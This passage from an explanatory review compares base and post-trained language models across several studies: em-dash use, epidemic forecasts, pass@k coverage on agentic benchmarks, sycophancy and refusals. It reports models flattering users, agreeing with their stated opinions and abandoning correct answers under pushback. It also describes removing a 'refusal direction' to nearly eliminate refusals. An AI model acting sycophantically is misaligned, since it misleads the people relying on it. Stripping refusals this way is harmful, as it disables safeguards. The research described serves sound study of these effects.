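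Freeburg asked twelve tuned models from five developers for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics. For one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, Freeburg also ran the base model, with ten essays from each version. The rates that matter most for the argument are these:

| Model | Requested essay length | Em dashes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 1,000 words | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 1,000 words | 0.00 |
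| GPT-4.1, base | not public | unknown |
| GPT-4.1, tuned | 1,000 words | 10.62 |
| GPT-4.1, tuned | 5,000 words | 14.03 |

Freeburg compares the Llama rates with GPT-4.1's rate of 14.03 and concludes that RLHF "is the variable that determines the outcome". That figure comes from a separate test with longer essays on only three topics. At the length of the Llama essays, GPT-4.1 had rates of 10.62 and 11.51 in two runs. The gap between the developers is very large either way, so this mismatch matters less than the problems with the inference.

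The base model's rate of 0.49 per 1,000 words comes from four dashes in 8,186 words. The tuned version wrote none in 9,241 words. If dashes occur independently, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 1.25 per 1,000 words for the base model and from 0 to 0.40 for the tuned one, so the intervals overlap. If both versions also had the same underlying rate, all four dashes would appear in the base model's essays about 5% of the time. But dashes tend to cluster within a text. If all four came from the same essay, the chance that the base model wrote it would be 47%.

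There is better evidence that the tuned model's rate is close to zero, since two tuned Llama models produced no em dashes in about 40,000 words in the main experiment. Post-training therefore probably reduced Llama's use of dashes, although the base model already used few. Freeburg's sample of eight published essays by human writers averaged 3.23 dashes per 1,000 words, more than six times the base model's rate. The base model's four dashes are thus poor evidence of a special tendency learned from markdown, because a model that only imitated human text would also use a few.

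The lack of an OpenAI base model is a more serious problem. The tuned GPT-4.1 writes 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words, but we can't tell whether post-training raised or lowered the rate. It would have risen about twentyfold if the base model wrote 0.5, but fallen slightly if the base wrote 12. Freeburg assumes that different developers' base models start with a similar tendency, but developers choose different pretraining data. Freeburg also discusses a rival explanation, that models pick up the habit from digitized nineteenth-century books, which used many em dashes. A developer that trained on more of these books could have a base model that already uses many em dashes.

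Freeburg has some evidence that tuning matters at OpenAI. According to the paper, chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged that the company had adjusted ChatGPT's use of em dashes in response to user preferences. The rate also fell from 10.62 in GPT-4.1 to 1.43 in GPT-5.4, though the newer model may differ in pretraining too. Neither fact shows that RLHF was the method, since a developer could also change the frequency of dashes by editing the example answers used in SFT.

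Freeburg later explains that "RLHF" is shorthand, and that the pattern reflects the combined effect of reward modelling, SFT data, the selection of training data, tokenizer design and default system prompts. Some of these are not part of post-training. Under this broader meaning, the conclusion is only that something developers do differently affects how often their models use dashes.

Freeburg also concedes that the theory is hard to test. It can explain a tuned model that uses many dashes, because post-training could have strengthened the tendency, and one that uses none, because post-training could have suppressed it. Counting dashes in tuned models is therefore a weak test by Cox and Logan's standard of severity, since a false theory would pass it too. A better test would compare the base and tuned versions of a model that uses many dashes, to measure whether post-training raised or lowered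 the rate. Researchers could already do this with DeepSeek V3, because DeepSeek published the base version and the tuned version wrote 6.95 dashes per 1,000 words. Freeburg says the comparison is impossible because OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek have not released base weights, which is wrong about DeepSeek.

### Forecasts by two sizes of Llama 3.1

*Is Capability a Liability?* uses a stronger design to study forecasts of quantities that grow at an accelerating rate and may then suddenly fall. Across 27 models, those with higher general capability scores made worse forecasts of simulated epidemics, with a rank correlation of −0.62. But more capable models also tend to be newer, and they come from developers with different tuning methods. The researchers therefore varied size and tuning within one family, comparing the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 at 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

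All four models forecast the same 100 epidemics and 100 control series that grow linearly. In each epidemic, new infections rise exponentially until a public-health intervention brings them down. The models saw 60 steps of the rise and had to continue the series for 210 more. The prompts contained only numbers, so that the base models would not be disadvantaged by failing to follow instructions. Each model continued every series ten times, and the spread of these continuations was its forecast.

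The researchers scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int \big(F(z)-\mathbb{1}[z\ge y]\big)^2\,dz$$

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or less, and y is the actual outcome. The term 𝟙[z ≥ y] is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If a forecast puts all its probability on one value, its score is the distance between that value and y, which is 0 when the value is right.

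Suppose the outcome is 100 cases. A forecast that gives 100 and 1,000 cases equal probability scores 0.5² × 900 = 225. A forecast that gives 100 cases a 90% chance and a million cases a 10% chance scores 0.1² × 999,900, or about 10,000. The second forecast gives the right value a higher probability, but its extreme upper tail leads to a much larger penalty. It would rank above the first if they were scored only on whether cases exceed 500, because it gives that event a 10% chance rather than 50%.

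The table shows the median scores at the final step and the share of series on which the tuned model's score was at least ten times worse than the base model's.

| Series and model size | Base | Tuned | At least ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics, 70B | 190 | 230 | 41% |
| Epidemics, 405B | 680 | 23,000 | 63% |
| Linear growth, 70B | 5.29 | 6.39 | 0% |
| Linear growth, 405B | 5.40 | 5.42 | 0% |

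Larger size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and together they worsened them more than their separate effects would predict. Going from 70B to 405B multiplied the base model's median score by about 3.6, and post-training multiplied the 70B model's by about 1.2. If these two effects combined by multiplication, the tuned 405B model's median would be about 800, but it was 23,000. The interaction remained significant when the researchers analysed the logarithms of the scores, so it does not depend only on a few enormous errors.

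The control series are evidence against the idea that post-training made the models worse at continuing numbers in general. On linear growth, the tuned 405B model did as well as its base, and the tuned 70B model was only about 20% worse. The tuned models' epidemic forecasts also got worse over time compared with those of their bases. After 16 steps, neither tuned model was ten times worse on any epidemic, but by step 90 the 70B model was ten times worse on 27% of epidemics and the 405B model on 51%. This fits the researchers' explanation that the models extrapolate early growth too far.

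Testing on a hundred epidemics makes the comparison of these four models precise, but the sample is still only two pairs, both from Meta. The very small p-values therefore apply only to those pairs on series of this kind. Because the pairs come from the same developer and generation, they probably share much of their post-training recipe and provide little more than one independent case. *Is Capability a Liability?* cites a 2023 finding by Gruver and colleagues that the chat version of Llama 2 also forecast worse than its base, which extends the pattern to another generation but not to another developer.

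The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate RLHF from the rest of Meta's post-training, such as instruction tuning and safety filtering. They also warn that the interaction might not appear if the models were asked for percentiles, as they were in the larger survey. Prompts made only of numbers suit a base model better than one tuned for conversation, and an unfamiliar format could affect epidemic forecasts more than linear ones.

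### What each study can claim

OpenAI's results show that GPT-4's post-training as a whole made its confidence in multiple-choice answers much less accurate on part of MMLU. Freeburg's results show that tuned models from different developers use em dashes at very different rates, and that Meta's post-training probably reduced an already low rate in Llama 3.1 8B. *Is Capability a Liability?* provides evidence that Meta's post-training made two Llama 3.1 models worse at forecasting simulated epidemics from raw numbers, and that the larger model got much worse than the smaller one did.

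## Whether post-training narrows what a model can solve, tested on fourteen pairs

Studying several model families can show whether an effect occurs beyond one developer's training recipe. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen model pairs to test whether post-training makes a model solve some tasks more reliably but others never, a trade-off it calls "sharpening". The tasks were agentic, meaning the model had to use tools, often over several steps, for example to search an online shop and buy a product that matched a description.

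### Accuracy, coverage and the tax

Accuracy, or pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Coverage, or pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}K = 1-(1-p)^K$$

A model that solves a task only 5% of the time has a 99.9% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, so a model with low accuracy can have high coverage.

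The Sharpening Tax compares how much two models gain from retries. For each model, one first calculates

$$S(K)=\frac{c_K-\dfrac{c_1+c_2+\dots+c_{K-1}}{K-1}}{1-c_1}$$

where cₖ is the model's pass@k, averaged over all tasks. The tax is the base model's S(K) minus the tuned model's. S(K) is zero if retries never help, and it is high if the model often fails at first and succeeds late.

Suppose a base model has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Its pass@1, pass@2 and pass@3 are 50%, 75% and 87.5%. The first two average 62.5%, so S(3) = (0.875 − 0.625)/0.5 = 0.5. After post-training, the model always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Retries no longer help, so its S(3) is zero and the tax is 0.5. With three attempts, it solves fewer tasks than the base model.

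If the tuned model instead always solved 90% of the tasks, the tax would still be 0.5, although the model would solve more tasks in three attempts than the base model does. A positive tax can mean that the tuned model has lost coverage or that it succeeds sooner. Oh and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but they also wrongly describe the tax as a measure of how much post-training shrinks coverage.

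### Results with 128 attempts per task

The pairs come from Google's Gemma-4 (four pairs), Mistral's Ministral-3 (three), and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (four) and Qwen3.5 (three). The models have between 3 and 35 billion parameters. Each model made 128 attempts at every task in three benchmarks:

- BFCL has 200 tasks that require function calls over several turns of conversation. A program checks whether the calls produced the right end state.
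- WebShop has 500 shopping instructions. An attempt counts as a success only if the purchase matches the instruction fully.
- ACEBench has 770 tool-use tasks, of which only 20 are multi-turn agentic tasks.

The tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of fourteen pairs and three benchmarks. One of the clearest losses of coverage was gemma-4-31B's on WebShop. The tuned model was more accurate on a single attempt, but the base model overtook it after about three attempts. With 128 attempts, the base model solved 87.6% of the tasks and the tuned model 56.0%.

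The share of WebShop tasks solved on every attempt rose from 0% for the base model to 26.0% for the tuned model, and the share never solved rose from 12.4% to 44.0%. A third of all the tasks were solved at least once by the base model but never by the tuned model, while the reverse was true of 1.4%.

When Oh and colleagues averaged the results for the largest model of each family over the three benchmarks, the base models overtook the tuned ones after about 22 attempts. The smallest base models never overtook their tuned versions. On WebShop, for example, the tuned version of gemma-4-E4B, the smallest Gemma-4 model, stayed ahead of its base at every number of attempts and finished at 65.2% against 48.6%. The researchers attribute this to post-training teaching small models basic skills they lack, such as writing a valid tool call.

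### Giving both models a fair test

Base models have no chat format and no fixed way to call a tool, so standard agentic benchmarks can't test them properly. Oh and colleagues wrote a harness, a program that connects the model to the benchmark. It describes the tools as Python functions, explains how to write a call, and converts the model's text into real calls. It also stops generation when the model starts writing the tool's reply itself. The prompt contains no solved examples.

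In a test on eight of the pairs, the harness raised the base models' average BFCL accuracy from 5.59% to 15.63%. Without it, six of the eight base models scored zero even with 32 attempts, probably because they didn't produce calls the benchmark could parse. The harness lowered the tuned models' average accuracy from 42.8% to 16.3%, so the researchers tested those models with each benchmark's default set-up.

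This choice is defensible, but the comparison depends heavily on it. The table shows average coverage at 32 attempts for the eight pairs, with the base model's figure first.

| Format | BFCL | WebShop | ACEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness for base, default for tuned | 49.1 / 61.9 | 49.2 / 51.8 | 87.7 / 87.4 |
| Harness for both | 49.1 / 37.1 | 49.2 / 48.2 | 87.7 / 84.4 |
| Default chat format for both | 15.2 / 61.9 | 39.5 / 51.8 | 89.2 / 87.4 |

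On BFCL, the base models lead by 12 points if both versions use the harness and trail by 47 if both use the chat format. Using the same format for both doesn't make the test fair, because only the tuned model has learned the chat format. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* that agents did worse with a more informative harness if they received it only after training than if they had also trained with it. A tuned model's low score in a new harness may therefore partly reflect unfamiliarity.

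In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by contrast, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave base models and their RLVR-trained versions the same prompt, usually the one from the RLVR training, and gave the base models no worked examples. This put the base models at a disadvantage, which makes their higher coverage more convincing.

The most useful check is to run both models in both formats and see whether the conclusion changes. For gemma-4-31B on WebShop, the base model with the harness solved 78.4% of the tasks within 32 attempts. The tuned model solved 52.0% in its default format and 54.4% with the harness, so the lack of a harness doesn't explain its lower coverage. Researchers should also count unreadable tool calls separately from calls that were readable but wrong. They could also briefly fine-tune the base model on the tool format alone, using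 unrelated tasks. If most of the difference then disappeared, it would have come from the format.

Other settings raise the same problem. Oh and colleagues sampled the base and tuned models at the same temperature, although a tuned model's probabilities are often already more concentrated. Raising the temperature usually increased the tuned models' coverage when they had many attempts, but barely helped gemma-4-31B. The researchers also switched off the tuned models' thinking mode, because longer reasoning uses more computation per attempt. With thinking on, the two tuned models they checked on BFCL improved, but their base models still caught up after many attempts.

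### Recounting by family and developer

A positive tax was much more common than a loss of coverage. On BFCL, gemma-4-12B had the highest tax of all fourteen pairs, yet its tuned version solved 74.0% of the tasks and its base only 47.0%. Most of that tax came from tasks that both versions solved, but that the tuned version solved in fewer attempts.

For each family, the table shows how often the tax was positive and how often each version had clearly higher coverage after 128 attempts. "Clearly" means that the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.

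| Family | Developer | Positive tax | Base clearly ahead | Tuned clearly ahead | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | Google | 12 of 12 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Ministral-3 | Mistral | 7 of 9 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | 10 of 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | 7 of 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| All | Three developers | 36 of 42 | 18 | 13 | 11 |

Averaged over all 42 combinations, coverage differs by less than half a point between the base and tuned models, but the differences on individual benchmarks are large. The tuned models lead by 14.0 points on BFCL, while the base models lead by 8.9 on WebShop and 4.0 on ACEBench.

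The 42 results are also far from independent, because each pair appears three times and half of the results come from Alibaba. The average tax is positive for all three developers, at 0.075 for Google and 0.031 for both Mistral and Alibaba. But even complete agreement among three developers can't reach significance in a sign test. On coverage, Google's and Alibaba's base models lead by one or two points on average, while Mistral's tuned models lead by 6.5.

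The recount therefore weakens the claim that modern post-training generally reduces coverage. It does not affect the finding that post-training can reduce coverage a great deal, because one pair is enough to establish that. The pattern among large models also still holds. On WebShop, the largest base model in each of the four families clearly covered more tasks than its tuned version, by 5.8 to 31.6 points.

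The share of tasks that the model solved on every attempt rose in all 42 combinations, but the share it never solved rose in 26 and fell in the other 16.

### When the recipe matters

The developers have not fully disclosed how they post-trained these models. Oh and colleagues call all the tuned models "RL post-trained" as shorthand and argue that their analysis does not depend on the exact training methods, because SFT and DPO also sharpen a model.

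The recipe doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know the bundled effect. A company choosing between the base and tuned versions of gemma-4-31B can measure the total difference between them without knowing which training step caused it. Oh and colleagues gave both models 32 trial attempts at each task, then used the tax to choose which model's attempts to rely on. In five of six comparisons, this covered more tasks than always using the tuned model, by up to 13.6 points.

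Higher coverage is useful only if someone can recognize the successful attempt and tolerate the failures. A programmer with automated tests can try 128 solutions and keep the one that passes, but a shopper can't let an agent make 128 purchases in the hope that one is right. First-attempt accuracy matters more to the shopper, and the tuned models do better on it.

The recipe does matter for explaining the loss of coverage or predicting it in another model. Oh and colleagues cite *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) for the claim that SFT and DPO sharpen too. That paper analyses a special case in which a model learns from its own answers, scored by its own confidence in them. Ordinary SFT uses answers from people or other models, which may contain solutions that the base model would almost never produce.

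Experiments with SFT have found both narrowing and broadening. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) found that longer SFT made Gemma-2-2B's reasoning steadily less varied. But Yue and colleagues found that a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had higher coverage than its base at every number of attempts they tested.

Controlled changes to SFT also affect coverage. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on varied SFT examples and another on examples similar to each other, then applied identical reinforcement learning to both. The copy trained on varied examples had coverage 3.4 to 10.4 points higher across fifteen levels of difficulty. *TailSFT* (2026) modified the SFT procedure itself for Olmo 3 7B and preserved more coverage than standard SFT.

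The stage at which answers become less varied also depends on the recipe. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much answers to the same prompt differed in meaning at each stage of Olmo 3. The Think model lost 62% of the base model's variety by the end of SFT and hardly any afterwards. The Instruct model, whose SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, was 38% below the base after SFT and lost another 23 points during DPO. Models that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base's variety on average.

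Text-davinci-002's stock replies showed a loss of variety, but a model can lose variety without losing coverage, because it can solve every problem in the same way each time. In Karouzos and colleagues' study, the models differed greatly in variety, yet all of them solved 94–97% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems within 16 attempts.

### Reinforcement learning from a fixed starting point

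Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison of released pairs is observational. Their own training runs provide better evidence about cause. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two puzzle games: Sokoban, in which the player pushes a box onto a target, and FrozenLake, in which the player crosses slippery ice without falling into a hole. They ran two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, five times each on each game. They tested the resulting models on 64 new puzzles per game, with 128 attempts per puzzle.

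| Model | Sokoban pass@1 | Sokoban pass@128 | FrozenLake pass@1 | FrozenLake pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.7 | 76.6 | 26.3 | 89.1 |
| PPO | 46.5 | 55.0 | 63.7 | 74.1 |
| GRPO | 36.5 | 55.3 | 63.4 | 77.8 |
| PPO with adaptive temperature | 61.1 | 69.7 | 65.0 | 80.0 |

Accuracy rose and coverage fell in both games. The models before and after training differ only in this reinforcement learning, so we can attribute the drop in coverage to it. But the starting model had already been tuned, so the experiment does not show what changes between a base model and its released version. The reward also came from the game, which makes this RLVR, not preference training.

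The last row shows the researchers' proposed remedy. During training, they raised the sampling temperature on puzzles the model kept failing and lowered it on those it usually solved. On Sokoban, this recovered about two thirds of the coverage that ordinary PPO had lost. The gain on FrozenLake was smaller than the uncertainty in either average. The Sokoban result suggests that, even within reinforcement learning, the loss of coverage depends on the training recipe, including how the model samples its attempts.

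### Adding abilities or making them reliable

In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Yue and colleagues argued for the second view. In their mathematics experiments, they applied RLVR directly to base models, without SFT, so the comparison isolated the effect of reinforcement learning, which comparisons of ordinary released pairs can't do. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models solved more when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points after 128 attempts. The base models also assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests these solutions were not new.

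*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no consistent loss of coverage. When reinforcement learning improved accuracy, it generally also improved pass@5 and pass@10. The two results are compatible because ten attempts may be too few for a base model to catch up.

Later work shows that training with reinforcement learning as one component can raise coverage. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gave models a teacher's guidance on problems at or beyond the limit of what they could solve, then used reinforcement learning to consolidate what they had learned. Accuracy and pass@256 both rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. The new solution methods came from the teacher, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone would have found them.

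Comparing two trained models can't settle the question unless both are also compared with the model they started from. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, trained a small Qwen model either with GRPO or by fine-tuning it on its own shortest correct answers. On hard mathematics problems, the GRPO model was not significantly better than the original, and the fine-tuned model was worse. Comparing only the two trained models would have made the GRPO model's higher accuracy look like a gain from reinforcement learning.

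Oh and colleagues extended the debate to tool use, where they had expected post-training to add more because such tasks are rarer in pretraining data. Their results for large models on WebShop fit the view that post-training mainly improves reliability, but some of their other results do not. On BFCL, the tuned gemma-4-12B solved 31% of the tasks when its base had failed them in all 128 attempts.

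Even so, failing 128 times doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. A model with a 1 in 200 chance of solving a task would fail every attempt 53% of the time. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. If one success in a thousand attempts is enough, a base model already has many of the abilities that people credit to post-training. But post-training that raises the success rate from one in a thousand to nine in ten does add an ability if abilities have to be dependable.

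## Base models that already behave like tuned ones

The difference between a base model and its tuned version depends on the base model as well as the tuning. Many base models already agree with users, refuse harmful requests and follow instructions, to widely varying degrees. The same post-training could therefore appear to have a large effect on one base model and almost none on another.

### Two companies' base models and one test of sycophancy

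In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's models on questions about politics, philosophy and natural language processing (NLP). Each prompt opened with a short autobiography in which the user stated an opinion. In one, Alice, an NLP researcher, rejects the claim that most recent work on open-ended text generation is on the wrong track, then asks whether the assistant agrees with the claim. Her question has only two possible answers, so a model that ignores her opinion should match it about half the time.

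The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, matched the user's view on more than 90% of the NLP and philosophy questions. Smaller models matched it much less often. The amount of RLHF made little difference, and models with no RLHF were about as sycophantic as the rest. Perez and colleagues thought this was worrying but perhaps to be expected, because pretraining data includes forums where people with similar views talk to each other.

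The result startled the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, because a well-calibrated base model has little reason to be nearly certain that an unknown assistant shares the user's opinion. In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size* (2023), nostalgebraist put the NLP questions to OpenAI's models and averaged the probability they gave to the answer that matched the user's view. The average was 53.7% for davinci and 53.5% for davinci-002, a newer base model. A commenter who worked at OpenAI reported 56.7% for the GPT-4 base model.

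Some of OpenAI's tuned models were very sycophantic. In an earlier, quicker run by nostalgebraist, code-davinci-002 scored 57%, while text-davinci-002, which OpenAI made from it without reinforcement learning, scored 95%. The score for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, was 93%. But text-davinci-001 scored only 60%, although OpenAI tuned it with the same method as text-davinci-002. So whether OpenAI used supervised tuning or reinforcement learning doesn't explain which models were sycophantic.

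Perez and others suggested several reasons why the two companies' base models differed:

- **The statistic.** Perez and colleagues had counted how often the agreeable answer was the more probable one. A model that gives it a probability of 54% on every question would score 54% by nostalgebraist's measure and 100% by theirs. But when nostalgebraist switched to their measure, the results were very similar.
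- **The wording.** Anthropic's prompts ended with the start of an answer, "I believe the best answer is". Adding these words raised davinci's score to 56.7% and lowered davinci-002's to 52.6%.
- **Hidden tuning.** Anthropic had sometimes trained models to imitate how they behaved after reading 14 conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. If it had done so here, the models with "0 steps" of RLHF would not have been true base models. nostalgebraist had already put this to Perez, who replied that the study used no such training.

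None of these accounts for the gap. That leaves differences in pretraining, which neither company has described in enough detail to check. Google's base models were closer to Anthropic's. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2023 study found sycophancy in PaLM base models with at least 62 billion parameters, and more of it after instruction tuning. Someone who had only Anthropic's models would conclude that tuning hardly affects agreement with the user's opinions, but comparing code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-002 would show an increase of 38 points.

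### The answer depends on the kind of sycophancy

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested stage checkpoints from three open pipelines, SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. They used three tests. One measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user argued against it, and another reused the opinion questions of Perez and colleagues. The last covered personal advice, and counted answers that validated users, avoided direct guidance or accepted a doubtful premise. These are the scores in percent, averaged over the three pipelines:

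| Test | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Agreeing with an opinion | 71.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 |
| Flattering advice | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |

Someone who compared only the base and final models could conclude that post-training lowers sycophancy by 16 points or raises it by 31, depending on the test. The base models' opinion scores are also well above the neutral score of 50%, unlike those of OpenAI's base models.

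Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, since the SFT checkpoints scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained models in every comparison. That percentage somewhat understates the effect of preference training on the opinion test, where half of the answers would match by chance. Tülu 3 rose from 84.8% after SFT to 92.0% after DPO. If we count only the part of each score above 50%, the SFT score is 83% of the DPO score. SFT can also pass on a teacher model's preference training, so a small change at the preference stage doesn't show that human preferences played only a small part. But the result still weakens the usual argument that RLHF must be responsible because tuned models are sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which offers a theory of how RLHF could increase sycophancy, also calls the existing evidence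 mostly observational.

Yao and colleagues explain why a base model may give in more often without being more easily influenced. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim outweighs the model's initial preference for its own answer. They measured this preference as

$$\text{gap}=\log\frac{p(\text{own answer})}{p(\text{claimed answer})}$$

and called the amount by which a claim reduces the gap its "push". Suppose a base model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and the wrong answer that the user will suggest 20%. The gap is 0.92. A tuned model that gives them 90% and 2% has a gap of 3.81. If the user's claim has a push of 2 on both models, the base model switches to the wrong answer and the tuned model doesn't. Counting switches would make the tuned model look more independent, although the claim influenced both equally.

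They applied this measure to 13 checkpoints from five lineages, using multiple-choice questions. All the base models already took claims in the prompt into account, and a professor's claim moved their answers more than one from an unreliable source. Post-training made the models firmer and changed how much these claims moved them. When the user replied to an answer with only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers. Post-training added a tendency to give in to this reply, and every post-trained checkpoint did so more often than its base, even on equally firm answers.

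This seems to contradict the first row of the table, where base models abandon correct answers more often than tuned models. But Yang and colleagues used objections that escalated from simple disagreement to reasons and citations, and they did not compare answers of equal firmness. Both results could be true if base models treat arguments and claims as evidence, while tuned models have also learned to back down when a user is merely dissatisfied.

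### What tuning strengthened inside Llama 3.1 8B

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that respond to a stated opinion. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They gave the model science questions with and without a wrong answer stated in the prompt, and kept the questions where the statement made it switch to that answer. They copied one head's output from the run without the statement into the run with it, and measured how far this restored the correct answer, from 0 (no recovery) to 1 (full recovery).

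Two groups of attention heads had large effects. Heads in the later layers retrieve whichever answer the model is about to give. A few heads in earlier layers carry the user's opinion, and switching off a small number of them removed most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy on ordinary questions.

The researchers then repeated the test on the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. A base model has no fixed convention that "I" refers to the user, so they replaced "I believe the answer is (B)" with "The answer is (B)" for both models. The late heads had almost the same effects in the two models. A regression of the tuned model's effects on the base model's had a slope of 1.01, and the ten strongest heads averaged 0.118 in one model and 0.117 in the other. The early heads also had effects in the base model, but the ten that were strongest in the tuned model averaged only 0.051 in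 the base model, compared with 0.116 in the tuned one.

Choosing the heads that are strongest after tuning exaggerates the increase, because some of them rank highly partly by chance. But this can't explain all of the increase, because across all the early heads the slope was 1.33 and the correlation 0.68, which implies that their effects are spread about twice as widely in the tuned model as in the base model.

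Post-training at Meta therefore seems to have amplified an existing mechanism instead of building a new one. The experiment used only questions on which both models gave in, so it doesn't show how often each model gives in. It also can't show which training step amplified the heads. "Sycophancy" may be the wrong word for the base model's behaviour, because documents seldom contradict an answer they have just stated. A base model that repeats the stated answer may only be predicting text well.

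### Refusals before any safety tuning

Base models can refuse harmful requests, though researchers commonly assumed that models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three base models, Qwen1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and to a tuned version of each. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a common refusal phrase, such as "I cannot". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the tuned models 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were responding to the harm.

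A base model's exact refusal rate means little, because small changes to the prompt can alter it greatly. In a later check, Pythia 12B, an older model with public training data, refused 13% of harmful requests after a bare prompt. When the prompt first described a helpful, polite assistant, the model refused all of them, though often by saying it did not understand or could not help.

Kissane and colleagues also compared the mechanisms behind refusal in base and tuned models. They computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average internal activations on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. Adding this direction to the base models' activations made them refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, and removing it nearly eliminated refusals in Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5. In these two models, directions taken from the tuned version also worked in the base version. Safety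 tuning had apparently strengthened a mechanism the base models already had, much as Llama's post-training strengthened the heads that carry opinions.

Chatbot text in the pretraining data is one likely source of these refusals, since web pages collected after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contain many of its answers. But LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests even though Meta collected its web data before then, so chatbot text can't be the whole explanation. As one commenter pointed out, human assistants also turn down harmful instructions. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, though, unlike the long moral explanations of its tuned version, and removing the refusal direction did not stop them. Newer base models may have learned from chatbots to refuse in the style of an assistant, even if they would have refused some requests anyway.

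Filtering the pretraining data could also make base models more likely to refuse harmful requests. Google filtered Gemma 2's data to reduce unwanted or unsafe text. Suppose a dataset contains 90 harmful requests that get compliant replies and 10 that get refusals. A filter that deletes 80 of the compliant exchanges raises the share of refusals from 10% to 50%. A commenter who proposed filtering as the main explanation later withdrew the argument because LLaMA 1 refuses too. The commenter still thought it plausible that filtering helps explain why newer models refuse more eloquently.

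### Safety work that a pair comparison leaves out

Filtering before the base release affects both models in a pair, so subtracting one model's score from the other's hides part of the filtering's effect. In a hypothetical example, companies A and B both release tuned models that refuse 90% of harmful requests, but only A filtered its pretraining data. A's base model refuses 50% of these requests and B's refuses 10%, so the difference within the pair is 40 percentage points for A and 80 for B.

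These differences correctly measure what happened after the base release. They are misleading only if the base model is treated as a model without any safety training, which would imply that B had done twice as much safety work. Converting the percentages to log-odds doesn't help, because the changes, 2.2 and 4.4, still differ by a factor of two.

Pretraining on chatbot answers creates the same problem for the study of preference training. Suppose RLHF made an early chatbot sycophantic, and a later developer's web data included thousands of its conversations. The new base model would tend to agree with users whenever a prompt looked like a chat. The developer's own preference training might then add almost no sycophancy, and a comparison of the base and tuned models would suggest that the behaviour comes from pretraining. That would be true of this model, but the behaviour would originally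 have come from the early chatbot's preference training.

To measure the hidden part, researchers would need a second base model trained the same way on unfiltered data, or on data without chatbot text. Kissane and colleagues instead used an older base model, LLaMA 1, which is an easier but weaker check. LLaMA 1 was also less capable than the newer models, and that could explain why it refuses differently.

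### Instruction data in pretraining

Some developers deliberately include instructions and answers in pretraining. Readers of Kissane and colleagues' post pointed out that Alibaba's report on Qwen2 mentions "high-quality multi-task instruction data", along with synthetic text from earlier Qwen models. Outsiders can't tell from this how much instruction data there was or what it contained, but the Allen Institute published the instruction data in Olmo 3's mid-training mix. Lambert notes that base models are becoming more flexible through mid-training and better data mixtures.

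A base model's behaviour can reveal such data. Kissane and colleagues found that the Qwen1.5 base model handled the special markers that separate the turns of a chat well. But the Gemma 2 base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense when given Gemma 2's chat format.

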